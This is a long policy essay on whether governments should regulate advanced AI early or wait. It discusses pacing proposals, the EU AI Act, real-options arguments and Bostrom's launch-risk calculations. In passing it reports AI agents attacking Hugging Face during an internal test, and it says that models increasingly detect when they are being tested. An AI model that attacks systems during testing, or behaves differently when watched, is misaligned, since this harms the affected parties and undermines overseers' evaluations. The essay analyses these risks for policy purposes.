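Capabilities have grown much faster. One common measure is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that a model can complete. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have both estimated that this length now doubles about every four months. At that rate, it would double nine times in three years. If models could do one-hour tasks at the start, they could do tasks of about 500 hours by the end, which is roughly three months of full-time work.

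AI may also be speeding up its own development. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, the evaluation organisation METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the mismatch between the pace of AI and the pace of politics to a scene from *The Lord of the Rings*, in which two hobbits urgently need help from Treebeard, a walking tree who takes a whole day to greet another tree.

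The comparison proves less than it seems to, because task length does not measure danger. A model that can do three months of programming may or may not be able to take over a computer network, and nobody knows which doubling, if any, would make a catastrophe possible. The four-month rate is also recent and may not last.

The AI Act's dates also don't show how quickly the EU could have acted. Part of the delay came from legislators choosing to postpone duties they had already passed. Most of the high-risk duties concern areas like hiring and credit, which have little to do with extinction. The Act's duties for general-purpose models, which are more relevant to catastrophic risk, began to apply in August 2025, a little over four years after the original proposal.

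Governments can move faster still when they already have the legal authority. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026, in *Fortune*) reports that the United States used export controls to suspend AI models for weeks in 2026, and that workers at those companies asked Washington to prepare for a slowdown. The suspension shows that a government can stop a product quickly, but not that the same government could quickly set up a testing regime or verify a treaty. CFG notes that satellites can find large data centres, but that outsiders cannot see what kind of model a company is training inside one.

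Companies can impose guardrails on themselves much faster than legislatures can pass laws. In September 2026, the lead sponsors of three state laws on advanced AI asked the leading developers to slow down together. They wrote that such coordination was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026). Amodei supports legislation, but says that "passing laws can take time" and that companies should set standards together in the meantime.

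### What supporters ask for

The mildest demand comes from employees of companies developing the most advanced AI. On 28 July 2026, they published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They worried that AI would soon be doing AI research, and that capabilities would then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. The letter had 1,134 signatories on the day it was published, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and Willison counted 1,324 a few days later.

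The letter's signatories asked for the ability to slow down if necessary, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The article adds that they disagree among themselves. They accept that guardrails take time and that capabilities may advance faster, but conclude only that someone should start developing ways to slow down. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defends the letter on these grounds in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, arguing that without groundwork, coordination will either fail or have to happen by much worse means. OpenAI endorsed the effort, but wrote of needing to slow down "at some point in the future". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that developers may have to pace AI so that society has time to "harden around" new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs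 face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

By September, Amodei wanted the slowdown to begin, citing the Hugging Face incident and the growing use of AI to build its successors. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek a global agreement. He specified that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. He argued that the risk would fall greatly if slowing down gained even an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities and companies used that time to make models safer.

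In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went further, outlining a law that would include risk assessments, testing and a limit on how fast AI systems can improve their successors. Companies would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to develop the next one, and would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further. Both rules would literally put guardrails before capabilities. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January. Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first and because he thinks companies can build it safely.

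The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds the 14-day wait absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares the situation to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. The driver needs to stop the car, and Amodei has offered to slow down slightly. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off. Waiting 14 days after each would add 84 days, while the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends would add 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two he hopes for. Both figures may overstate the delay, since a company could continue its research with older models while it waited.

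Several US legislators also want development to stop. Congressman Ro Khanna called for a ban on self-improving AI and for criminal penalties, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

The best-known call for a ban, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, organised the statement in October 2025, and its signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon, as Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI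 Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported.

This places the burden of proof on developers, as strong forms of the precautionary principle do. Even proof of safety would not be enough if the public objected. The signatories do not define scientific consensus or say who would decide whether it exists. But their ban would cover only superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* says that other AI tools could help solve humanity's most pressing problems.

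Wolf supports acting early. In The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026), he concludes that governments should certainly try to regulate AI, although the attempt will in all probability fail. By September he had come to favour slowing AI down, in a column The Irish Times ran as *'I told you so' will be too late* (2026). An attempt that will probably fail can still be worth making. With the figures in example B, a guardrail costs 10 and would avert an expected loss of 40 if it worked, so it is better than never acting if it has more than a one-in-four chance of working.

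All these people could accept the same four premises. They disagree mostly about what the guardrail should be, and their answers range from developing tools for later use to a permanent prohibition. A wide coalition for "guardrails first" therefore doesn't show that any particular guardrail has wide support.

### Guarding against the wrong thing

The weakest part of the argument is its unstated premise that people can design a good guardrail before the capability exists. The AI Act is a useful test because the Commission proposed it 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The legal scholar Noam Kolt examined the European and American proposals of that period in an article on "algorithmic black swans", his term for unexpected AI disasters with extreme effects. He found that the proposals largely missed three problems: general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, the spread of AI to criminals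 and other malicious users, and damage to social and political institutions.

Legislators added duties for general-purpose models before they passed the Act. Supporters of early guardrails can argue that this was possible because a bill was already under way. Opponents can reply that the Commission spent its early effort on the wrong systems and was lucky that the bill could still be changed. CFG thinks the time to act is running out, but it still worries that the EU's rules are premature and may lock institutions into an approach that doesn't fit how AI develops.

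Kolt gives reasons to expect more surprises. Capabilities sometimes appear suddenly. For example, longer training took one model from complete failure to almost perfect accuracy on logic and mathematics questions. People also notice only the capabilities they test for. A model could pass a release test for help with pathogens and still be dangerous for some other reason.

Amodei also thinks the pauses proposed in 2023 made little sense at the time, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks of stronger ones. He thinks extra time is useful now because today's models are worth studying. If he is right, a pause can come too early as well as too late. But this applies only to guardrails meant to buy time for research. A company can, for example, protect its model weights from theft without knowing exactly what its next model will be able to do.

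An early rule may also target the right risk and still achieve little. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes mandatory risk reports but doubts that anyone could design a requirement that would be hard for a determined company to game. He claims that Anthropic already has one framework for complying with California's law and another for its real decisions.

One response is to adopt a broad guardrail, such as a ban on superintelligence, which would work without anyone having to predict how superintelligence might do harm. A ban would also forgo whatever good the technology would have done, and someone would still have to decide which systems it covers. Pacing raises the same problem. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines pacing as controlling when AI systems above a specified level of capability are developed. A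 regulator would need a reliable measure of that level, but models are getting better at detecting when they are being tested, which can make test results less reliable.

Kolt recommends a portfolio of different guardrails that are unlikely to fail for the same reason, along with continual experiments to find better ones. This is sensible if each guardrail imposes little burden, but the burdens add up, and several weak guardrails may not amount to a strong one.

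Another response is to make the guardrail easy to replace. Example B shows how much this could matter. Suppose the guardrail the government can design now would prevent only half the loss, but if it waits, it will learn whether the technology is dangerous and how to prevent all of the loss. As before, the chance of danger is 10%, the loss is 400, and each guardrail costs 10.

If the government could never replace the early guardrail, acting now would cost 10 + 0.1 × 200, or 30. Waiting costs 1 + 39q, where q is the chance that the window closes. Acting now is then better only if q is above 29 ÷ 39, or about 74%.

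If the government could replace the early guardrail while the window was open, but could not recover its cost, it would lose 10 when the technology was safe, 20 when it was dangerous and the window was open, and 210 when it was dangerous and the window had closed. The expected loss is 11 + 19q, so acting now is better if q is above 50%.

If it could also recover 8 of the original 10 when it lifted or replaced the early guardrail, the expected loss would be 3 + 19.8q. Acting now would then be better if q were above about 10%.

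So a poorly designed guardrail can still be worth imposing early, provided that the government can easily revise it. But laws are often hard to revise, and CFG expects the AI Act to be difficult to amend. The EU did amend it within two years of its taking effect, though the amendment postponed the high-risk duties. Anthropic's 14-day wait is much easier to change. Amodei says the company may lengthen it, but no law requires the wait, so the company could also abandon it.

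## The case for waiting before regulating

The harder a law is to revise, the riskier it is to pass before anyone knows what it should require. Because of this risk, people who favor waiting would let companies keep building and deploying AI under existing law, and would add new rules once real problems appear.

### The regulator's option

Rinehart takes the argument from finance, where a firm that can delay an investment, such as building a widget factory, has a "real option". He argues that regulators have the same kind of option because they can act now or keep the power to act later, when they know more. In his view, an assessment of a new rule should include the value of that flexibility as well as the rule's immediate benefits.

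As example B showed, this flexibility is worth much less if the government can lift a guardrail and recover most of its cost. Rinehart's argument therefore depends on an unstated premise, that laws are hard to reverse. Dickinson (2026) gives reasons to believe this in *Law Proofing the Future*. Legislatures are slow, and the companies with the most at stake can capture them. Legislators also cannot gather the scattered, fast-changing knowledge that a detailed rule would need. The procedures for changing an agency's rule are so burdensome that officials avoid the work and the rule goes out of date, which lawyers call ossification. Dickinson would leave most new problems to the general law of negligence, contract and fraud, which judges can adapt case by case.

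Existing law would still apply to AI companies while governments waited to regulate. Rinehart counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents that bear on AI, as well as consumer protection law and the power to recall products. In *Regulating AI* (Pethokoukis and Howell, 2024), an interview for the American Enterprise Institute, the regulation scholar Bronwyn Howell recommends gathering more information first and keeping the tools ready in case of disaster, which she says nobody will have needed if no disaster comes.

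Rinehart admits that waiting also burdens businesses, because the regulator's option to act later leaves them facing legal uncertainty. He thinks this helps explain why Meta supports a federal law on children's apps, since one federal rule is easier to comply with than a series of state laws and lawsuits.

### Learning from mistakes

Thierer's doctrine of permissionless innovation makes waiting to regulate the default. In a passage that Kaivanto quotes, Thierer writes that problems, "if any develop, can be addressed later". He fears that policies built around worst-case scenarios will stop people from trying things whose benefits nobody can foresee. The early internet is a popular example of the case for waiting, and even Winter and Bullock, who reject the doctrine for AI, think the US government's hands-off approach to the internet has held up well. Howell qualifies the comparison, noting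 that the internet began as a national security project in a controlled setting, which may have made people more willing to trust it.

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky distinguished anticipation, in which a central authority tries to predict and prevent dangers, from resilience, the capacity to cope with dangers after they appear. In his view, societies become safe mostly through trial, error and recovery. The same technology often brings both harm and protection, and nobody can fully separate them beforehand. A society that forbids any trial without a guarantee against error therefore loses discoveries and wealth that would have made it safer. For instance, a country with good hospitals and active laboratories will cope better with a disease that nobody predicted.

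Wildavsky still thought anticipation made sense when people could predict a danger well and knew what to do about it. Howell's example of bad anticipation is the old requirement that a man with a flag walk in front of each car. Legislators had runaway horses in mind, she says, although a car was easier to control than a horse. Pedestrians learned to watch for the flag and were unprepared for faster cars when the flags went away.

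### "AI as Normal Technology"

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply the idea of resilience to AI. They use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because companies have to turn each new capability into products and people then have to change how they work. Gains from electricity did not appear in productivity statistics until nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, partly because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

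Adoption is even slower where mistakes have serious consequences. A sepsis prediction tool, for example, seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. If organisations keep finding such failures before they depend on a system, regulators will have time to respond to problems as they arise. After automated trading apparently contributed to a sudden stock market crash in 2010, regulators introduced new circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically.

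Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to use this time to build resilience. Some of their proposals, such as early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, would help whatever AI turns out to be. Others, such as encouraging open models, would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor would pursue these cautiously for now and make governments readier to change course. They reject what they call nonproliferation, limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for instance through licences or a ban on open-weight models. They argue that it would concentrate AI in a few companies and that a single leak could defeat it.

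So they only partly favor waiting. They support transparency rules now, and think governments must regulate dangerous new uses as they arise. They also point out that regulation can help a technology spread. In the United States, registrations of small drones rose rapidly after the aviation regulator set clear rules in 2016.

In May 2026 they published an update, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who admires their account of the economy but doubts their account of safety. They explain that their argument from slow adoption applies to jobs but not to misuse, because an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Their argument about misuse rests on the balance between attack and defence. Automated tools have for years found software flaws at a scale no human could match. Anyone could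 download these tools, but defenders gained more because they had better access to their own systems.

In the update, Narayanan and Kapoor note that teenagers brought down leading websites in the early years of the internet, and they expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. They estimate that nonproliferation could keep a capability out of general circulation for a few months at most, so the urgent task is to strengthen defences. But they call the US government's record on resilience "underwhelming". That judgement is hard to reconcile with Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, which describe preparation for catastrophic risks as "on track". Resilience takes money and planning, so a government that simply waits will lack defences as well as restrictions.

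Some evidence since the original essay also counts against it. The day after the update, a post in Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, criticised Google's claim that AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt, but accepted "mounting evidence" that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no human help. The attack on Hugging Face came two months later. The essay had assumed that risks come mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it, but the agents in that attack did their damage during an internal test, before any customer had adopted them. Slow adoption does not protect against such accidents. However, people survived this one and could learn from it, as Wildavsky's theory would predict.

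### A law that technology overtook

Critics of early regulation often cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Authors Alliance's *I Made You a Mixtape (Secs. 1001–1010)* (2026) traces it to digital audio tape, which Sony introduced in 1987. Ordinary cassettes lost quality with each round of copying, but the new tape could make perfect copies, and record companies feared that people would stop buying music.

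Congress offered a compromise that let consumers copy music for personal use but required manufacturers and importers of digital recorders to pay 2% of each machine's price (at least $1 and at most $8) into a fund for the music industry. Each machine also had to include a lock that blocked copies of copies.

Digital tape never became popular with consumers, who turned to computers instead. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that the Act's definition of a digital musical recording excluded music stored on a computer's hard drive. Computers were therefore exempt from both the levy and the lock. In *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc* (O'Scannlain, 1999), the record companies asked a federal appeals court to apply the Act to the Rio, an early MP3 player. The court refused because the Rio took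 its music from a hard drive. Congress had passed the Act less than seven years earlier. The royalty fund still held more than $5 million in 2000, but it had paid everything out by 2015.

The Act is good evidence that legislators can regulate the wrong device, but weaker evidence that early rules hold technology back, since computers and MP3 players spread anyway. Its visible cost was modest. Authors Alliance recalls, for example, that five blank discs sold for music cost about as much as fifty ordinary ones. But if developers could avoid a rule meant to prevent a catastrophe as easily as the Rio's maker avoided the Act, the public would have what Pethokoukis, in his interview with Howell, called a false sense of security.

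Whether waiting would have produced a better law is less clear. By 1999 Congress would have known that computers mattered more than tape, but by then many people were already copying music on computers, and a levy on them would have met much stronger opposition. Authors Alliance thinks Congress could have avoided the mistake in 1992 by asking any technologist, who would have explained that a machine able to process digital data can copy digital music. If so, Congress needed better advice more than more time. Authors Alliance contrasts the Act with the Copyright Act of 1976, which anticipated later technology remarkably well, though only after decades of consultation with experts.

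### How hard rules are to remove

The real-options argument depends more on whether governments can correct early rules than on whether those rules are wrong. Old rules often shape new ones. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 banned getting around the copy lock on digital audio recorders. It was the first ban of its kind in US law, and Congress adopted a broader version in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. According to *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, the drafters of the later law had physical piracy devices in mind, but pirates used free software, and courts applied the ban to computer code and even to links.

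Agencies can also outlast their purpose. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 to regulate railways. Congress removed much of the commission's power over rail and road freight in 1980, but did not abolish it until 1995.

Companies that benefit from a rule have a reason to defend it. Howell expects the cost of complying with AI regulation to drive out all but the richest firms. Dickinson gives the example of a Mississippi law that requires social media platforms to check users' ages. Bluesky, a small rival of the large platforms, stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon, another small rival, said it did not have the means to comply. A large platform that can afford the checks would gain little from repeal.

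But governments do reverse themselves. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. Narayanan and Kapoor report that court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce. The EU postponed its high-risk AI duties before they took effect. In both cases the rules burdened businesses that could fight back. Rules that seriously constrain large companies may therefore be less likely to last than rules those companies can tolerate. If so, people who fear overregulation can be somewhat reassured, but anyone relying on a strict guardrail should worry that it will be weakened.

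Legislators can also write an end date into a law. Congress did this with 16 of the surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. It extended the other two several times before they lapsed in 2020. A sunset clause forces legislators to vote again, but fear of being blamed for the next attack may lead them to renew the law. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends reviewing rules often, updating them quickly and stating each rule's purpose clearly in its text.

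These are selected cases, so they cannot show how often rules last. They do show that whether a rule lasts depends on how legislators write it and who gains from it. A testing requirement that an agency can suspend commits a government to much less than a licensing system with its own staff and a group of licensed companies that want to keep competitors out. The real-options argument for waiting is therefore weaker against the testing requirement.

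### Keeping the option alive

A financial option expires if its holder waits too long. A government's option to regulate AI may expire too, for instance if developers publish the weights of a dangerous model. In example B, waiting became the worse choice once the chance of this exceeded about 23%. Rinehart replies that critics of waiting overlook the robust tools regulators already have. This is reasonable for consumer fraud, but a product recall cannot retrieve model weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

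A government can also lose the option by failing to prepare, since Winter and Bullock argue that preparation takes years. Howell's advice to have the tools ready implies that somebody must build and pay for them before the disaster. Rinehart's one remark about existential risk, that "detection is more important than prevention", also implies early preparation, because detecting a dangerous capability requires people with access to the model and some way of making companies report what they find. Detection is useful only if someone can then prevent the harm.

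The value of waiting also depends on learning something in the meantime. Howell trusts companies to look for problems because releasing a harmful product is not in their interest. But Kolt (2024) argues that leading AI laboratories face heavy pressure to outpace competitors and are unlikely to bear the full social cost of the harm they cause. Howell also cites a Stanford count of 123 harmful AI incidents in 2023, a tiny number compared with how often people used AI. But Narayanan and Kapoor warn that one well-known database, the AI Incident Database, takes its cases from news reports, which are a biased selection. Even a complete count of ordinary failures would be little help in estimating the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened.

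Trial and error also requires that people survive the errors. Suppose a society tries 100 new technologies, each with a 1% chance of serious failure. It should expect about one failure, which it can learn from if it recovers. But if any failure would be final, the society has only about a 37% chance of getting through all 100. Hardly any past technology could have caused a final failure, so the good record of trial and error is weak evidence about one that could. Wildavsky's exception for predictable dangers does not resolve this problem, because an AI catastrophe might be both hard to predict and impossible to recover from.

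### Recoverable harms

Supporters of waiting can reply that most proposed AI rules don't address irreversible failures. Howell observes that the EU's law concentrates on problems from earlier technology, such as bias and deepfakes. If software unfairly rejects job applicants, they can sue, the employer can replace the software, and legislators can write a better rule next year. Some victims will never be fully compensated, which is a reason to help them quickly, but the government can still regulate hiring software later, so the real-options argument for waiting is strong for rules like these.

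If the argument for waiting succeeds because the harms are recoverable, it cannot support delaying guardrails against irreversible harms. Someone could consistently oppose a new law on hiring software while supporting a duty to protect the weights of models that could help build a biological weapon.

Winter and Bullock make this point against the libertarian position as a whole. They sympathise with its account of history, including the damage overregulation may have done to nuclear power. But they argue that support for leaving AI to the market usually rests, "at least tacitly", on doubts about how capable AI will become. Even a committed libertarian would restrict private purchases of nuclear weapons. If AI became as important militarily as nuclear fission, the government would have to regulate it in some way.

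Narayanan and Kapoor make this assumption explicit. They reject the idea of a sudden leap to superintelligence, which they consider incoherent as people usually conceive of it, and they present their forecast as a median outcome rather than a certainty. The charge fits Rinehart better, since he moves from ordinary regulation to existential risk in a single sentence. Winter and Bullock concede to his side that it would probably have been foolish to write detailed rules for nuclear weapons before anyone was developing them, and transformative AI does not exist yet either.

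A supporter of waiting could be 90% confident that AI will remain a normal technology. If AI would be dangerous otherwise, the chance of danger is 10%, the same as in example B. That confidence would justify waiting only if the government were also fairly sure that it could still act later.

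## The case that delay costs lives

Someone can expect AI to far surpass human ability, think it may well kill everyone, and still oppose a long delay. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes such a case by counting deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, mostly from ageing and disease, which a superintelligence might learn to cure. Bostrom compares building one to risky surgery rather than to Russian roulette, the comparison opponents have used. The patient has severe heart disease and may die during the operation, but will soon die without it.

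The argument counts against a guardrail only to the extent that the guardrail delays deployment, so it is a much stronger objection to a ban on superintelligence than to a release test that takes three weeks.

### Launch now or never

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that without it, people alive today would live another 40 years on average. If the launch succeeds, new medicine permanently lowers everyone's yearly chance of death to about 0.07%, that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. Life expectancy is then about 1,400 years. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once.

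If x is the chance of failure, launching gives people (1 − x) × 1,400 more years on average, and never launching gives them 40. Launching therefore raises life expectancy whenever x is below 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400, or about 97%.

That limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If medicine raised the average to only 60 years, the limit would be 1 − 40 ÷ 60, or about 33%. Even that limit would allow a one-in-three chance of killing everyone to give each person 20 more years. The limit is so high because the calculation counts only years of life for existing people. It gives no weight to anyone born later, or to the difference between 8 billion separate deaths and the end of humanity.

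### How long to wait

People could also postpone the launch while researchers make the system safer. Let p be the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, r the proportion by which safety research reduces that chance each year, and m the proportion of people who die each year in the meantime. Slightly simplified, Bostrom's condition for waiting is:

r · p ÷ (1 − p) > m

Suppose 1,000 people face a 20% risk of dying in a launch, and that risk falls by a tenth each year. Their annual death rate from other causes is 2.5%, which corresponds to 40 more years of life on average. If they wait a year, 25 of them die. Five of those would have died in the launch anyway, so waiting causes 20 additional deaths. It also lowers the launch risk from 20% to 18%, which saves 20 lives, so they break even. At a risk of 50%, waiting another year would save 50 lives and lose about 12, so they should wait.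 At 5%, it would save 5 and lose about 24, so they should launch.

Binder published an earlier form of this condition on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2021. It compares the danger that builds up while people wait (a state hazard) with the one-off danger of the launch (a step hazard). The best time to launch is when the proportional growth rate of the chance of success equals the rate of background danger. In the example, the chance of success rises from 80% to 82%, a proportional gain of 2.5%, which matches the death rate.

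Bostrom's full formula also counts deaths after a successful launch, and gives these waiting times:

| Yearly fall in launch risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1%** | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years |
| **10%** | Launch now | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| **50%** | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| **90%** | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

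In this model, long waits make sense only when the risk is high and research reduces it at a moderate or slow pace. If research is fast, the system is soon safe enough to launch, and if it is very slow, people die waiting for little improvement. When the risk is 50% and falls by only 1% a year, for example, the best choice is to launch at once. Stalled safety research is therefore often a reason to go ahead, although most supporters of guardrails would treat it as a reason to stop.

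The 2.5% death rate also needs correcting. It gives the right average lifespan but overstates how many people would die during a short delay. With about 8 billion people alive, 62 million deaths a year is a rate of just under 0.8%. The rate among people alive today will rise as they age, but 0.8% is much more accurate for a delay of a year or two. The break-even launch risk then falls from 20% to about 7%, so the same method supports a short delay at much lower levels of risk than the table suggests.

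### Impatience, better lives and risk aversion

The calculation so far counts a year of life in the 2900s as much as next year. Bostrom also tries a discount rate of 3%, so that each year counts 3% less than the one before. This reduces the value of the centuries people might gain but barely changes the weight given to the danger of dying soon. He then assumes that life after a successful launch would be twice as good as it is now. Finally, he adds risk aversion, so that extra years matter less to someone who already has many.

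The next table adds these assumptions one at a time. The waiting times are Bostrom's, and the limits come from applying his formulas to the choice between launching now and never launching.

| Assumptions | Highest acceptable risk if the alternative is never | Wait at 50% risk falling 10% a year | Wait at 50% risk falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Every year counts equally** | 97% | 9.4 years | None |
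| **3% discount rate** | 44% | 11.3 years | 29 years |
| **Life also twice as good** | 72% | 6.7 years | None |
| **Risk aversion as well** | 61% | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

The best length of delay varies by only a few years when research makes reasonable progress, but when progress is slow it ranges from zero to 29 years, depending on assumptions about which reasonable people disagree.

Bostrom also assumes only mild risk aversion, at a level taken from studies in health economics. He remarks that few people would bet their lives on a coin flip that might double their remaining years. Someone with the risk aversion he uses would accept a 60% chance of doubling their remaining years and a 40% chance of dying immediately. Anyone who would refuse that gamble should want a lower launch risk than the last row implies.

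### A short pause near the end

Safety research may not progress at a steady rate. Bostrom expects researchers to learn fastest once they have the real system to study, so he separates the years before AGI exists from a deliberate pause between building it and deploying it widely. In his scenarios, the risk of launching AGI falls by 5% or 10% a year before it exists. Once it exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about three and a half months, by 25% over the next year, and much more slowly after that. The first 16 months of the pause therefore remove nearly half the risk. If the rate is then 5% a year, the next five years remove less than a quarter of what is left.

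The best pause is usually short. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI is five years away and the launch risk falls by 5% a year until then. The pause should last about 4 months if today's risk is 5%, 9 months if it is 20%, and 16 months if it is 50%. At a risk of 20% or 50%, a decision-maker who could also make AGI arrive sooner should get it immediately and then pause for 16 months.

He assumed these rates to make the idea concrete, and nobody has measured them. If having the real system did not speed up safety research, there would be much less reason to hurry to build it. The scenarios also place all of AI's danger at launch. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so a system may also do harm during the pause, while researchers study it.

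Bostrom then lets the decision-maker learn about the risk as well as reduce it. When AGI first exists, the chance that launching it would kill everyone could be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, all equally likely. The decision-maker runs a test each time research has cut this risk by another fifth, and the system's chance of failing equals its current risk. A system with a 5% risk passes 95% of the time and one with a 20% risk passes 80%, so a single pass is only weak evidence of which one she has. Repeated failures do show when a system is very likely to kill everyone.

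When tests are available, the best plan is to launch early after a run of passes and keep working after failures. In one scenario, testing raised the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and lowered the average risk at launch from 15% to 11.5%. In another, it cut the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years, while the average risk rose slightly. The overall gain was below 4% in all eight scenarios, partly because Bostrom assumed infrequent and unreliable tests. This plan also depends on whoever is in charge being willing to stop after a failure, and a company with rivals close behind may not be.

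### How a pause can do harm

Bostrom's model supports a pause, but he does not conclude that governments should impose one. He lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. If a pause came too early, people might decide it was pointless and refuse another when it would help. An exemption for national security could push the work into military programmes with less oversight. If chips and algorithms kept improving while AI development stopped, capabilities could jump when the pause ended, and people would have had no practice living with weaker systems.

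A temporary pause might also become permanent. If whoever is in charge is always young and healthy enough to gain by waiting, they may postpone the launch each time the date arrives. Bostrom thinks never building superintelligence would be an enormous loss, and he worries most about this outcome under a strict global ban, because no country could continue development.

Bostrom is more favourable to a pause by the leading developer, which could use some of its lead to make its system safer. Such a pause would need no new agency and would end when a rival caught up. But he thinks any lead is currently only a few months, and many of his scenarios call for a pause of more than a year, which a single company probably could not manage without losing its lead. He thinks the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time, with inspectors checking that the biggest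 data centres were idle. Governments would have to work out how to do that before AGI arrived, so even people who want AGI quickly have a reason to prepare for a pause.

### Whether the cures would come

Bostrom assumes the medical gains and offers little evidence for them. Without discounting, however, the acceptable risk stays high even if the gains are unlikely. Suppose a successful launch has only a 10% chance of bringing lifespans of 1,400 years, and lifespans otherwise stay as they are. The average after a successful launch is then 176 years, and the limit on acceptable risk is still 77%, because a small chance of an enormous gain dominates the average. People who distrust that kind of reasoning when it supports guardrails against an unlikely catastrophe should distrust it here too. With a 3% discount rate, the same doubt about the gains lowers the limit much further, from 44% to about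 7%.

Fewer people would die during a delay if cures could come without AGI. Bostrom accepts that anti-ageing treatments from ordinary research or more limited AI would justify a longer wait. In one scenario, AGI is available now, with a launch risk of 80%. If mortality before launch fell as low as he expects it to be after launch, the best pause would lengthen from about 6 years to 18.

He thinks such a fall in mortality is unlikely to happen quickly, because new treatments need clinical trials and then years to reach most of the world. Those obstacles would presumably slow a superintelligence's cures too, yet in Bostrom's model mortality falls as soon as the launch succeeds. A delay in the cures matters less than it seems to, since ten more years of ordinary mortality would lower the 97% limit by only about one percentage point. Whether the cures would work at all matters more. The economist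 Charles Jones, whose models weigh economic growth against extinction risk, also found that people should tolerate much more risk if AI reduces mortality.

### Who would benefit, and who agreed

An average over everyone alive hides a conflict between older and younger people. Someone who can expect to live 8 more years has a yearly death rate of 12.5%, compared with about 1.7% for someone who can expect 60. If the launch risk falls by a tenth each year, the older person should accept a launch once the risk is below 56%, but the younger one should wait until it is below 14%.

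Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst off would shorten the wait. He rejects the view that years beyond about 70 add little to a life, which would lengthen the wait. He cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

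He also assumes that everyone who survives the launch gets the treatment. If only 1% of people did, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be about 54 years, and the calculation would allow a launch risk of about 25%. The other 99% would then face a one-in-four chance of death and gain nothing. Bostrom sets aside the question of who benefits in his paper, but whether the gamble is fair could easily depend on the answer.

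An AI launch would put everyone at risk whether they agreed or not, unlike a heart operation, which the patient can refuse. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström calls for the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. He admits that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban. He expects that most people would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000, though he cites no survey.

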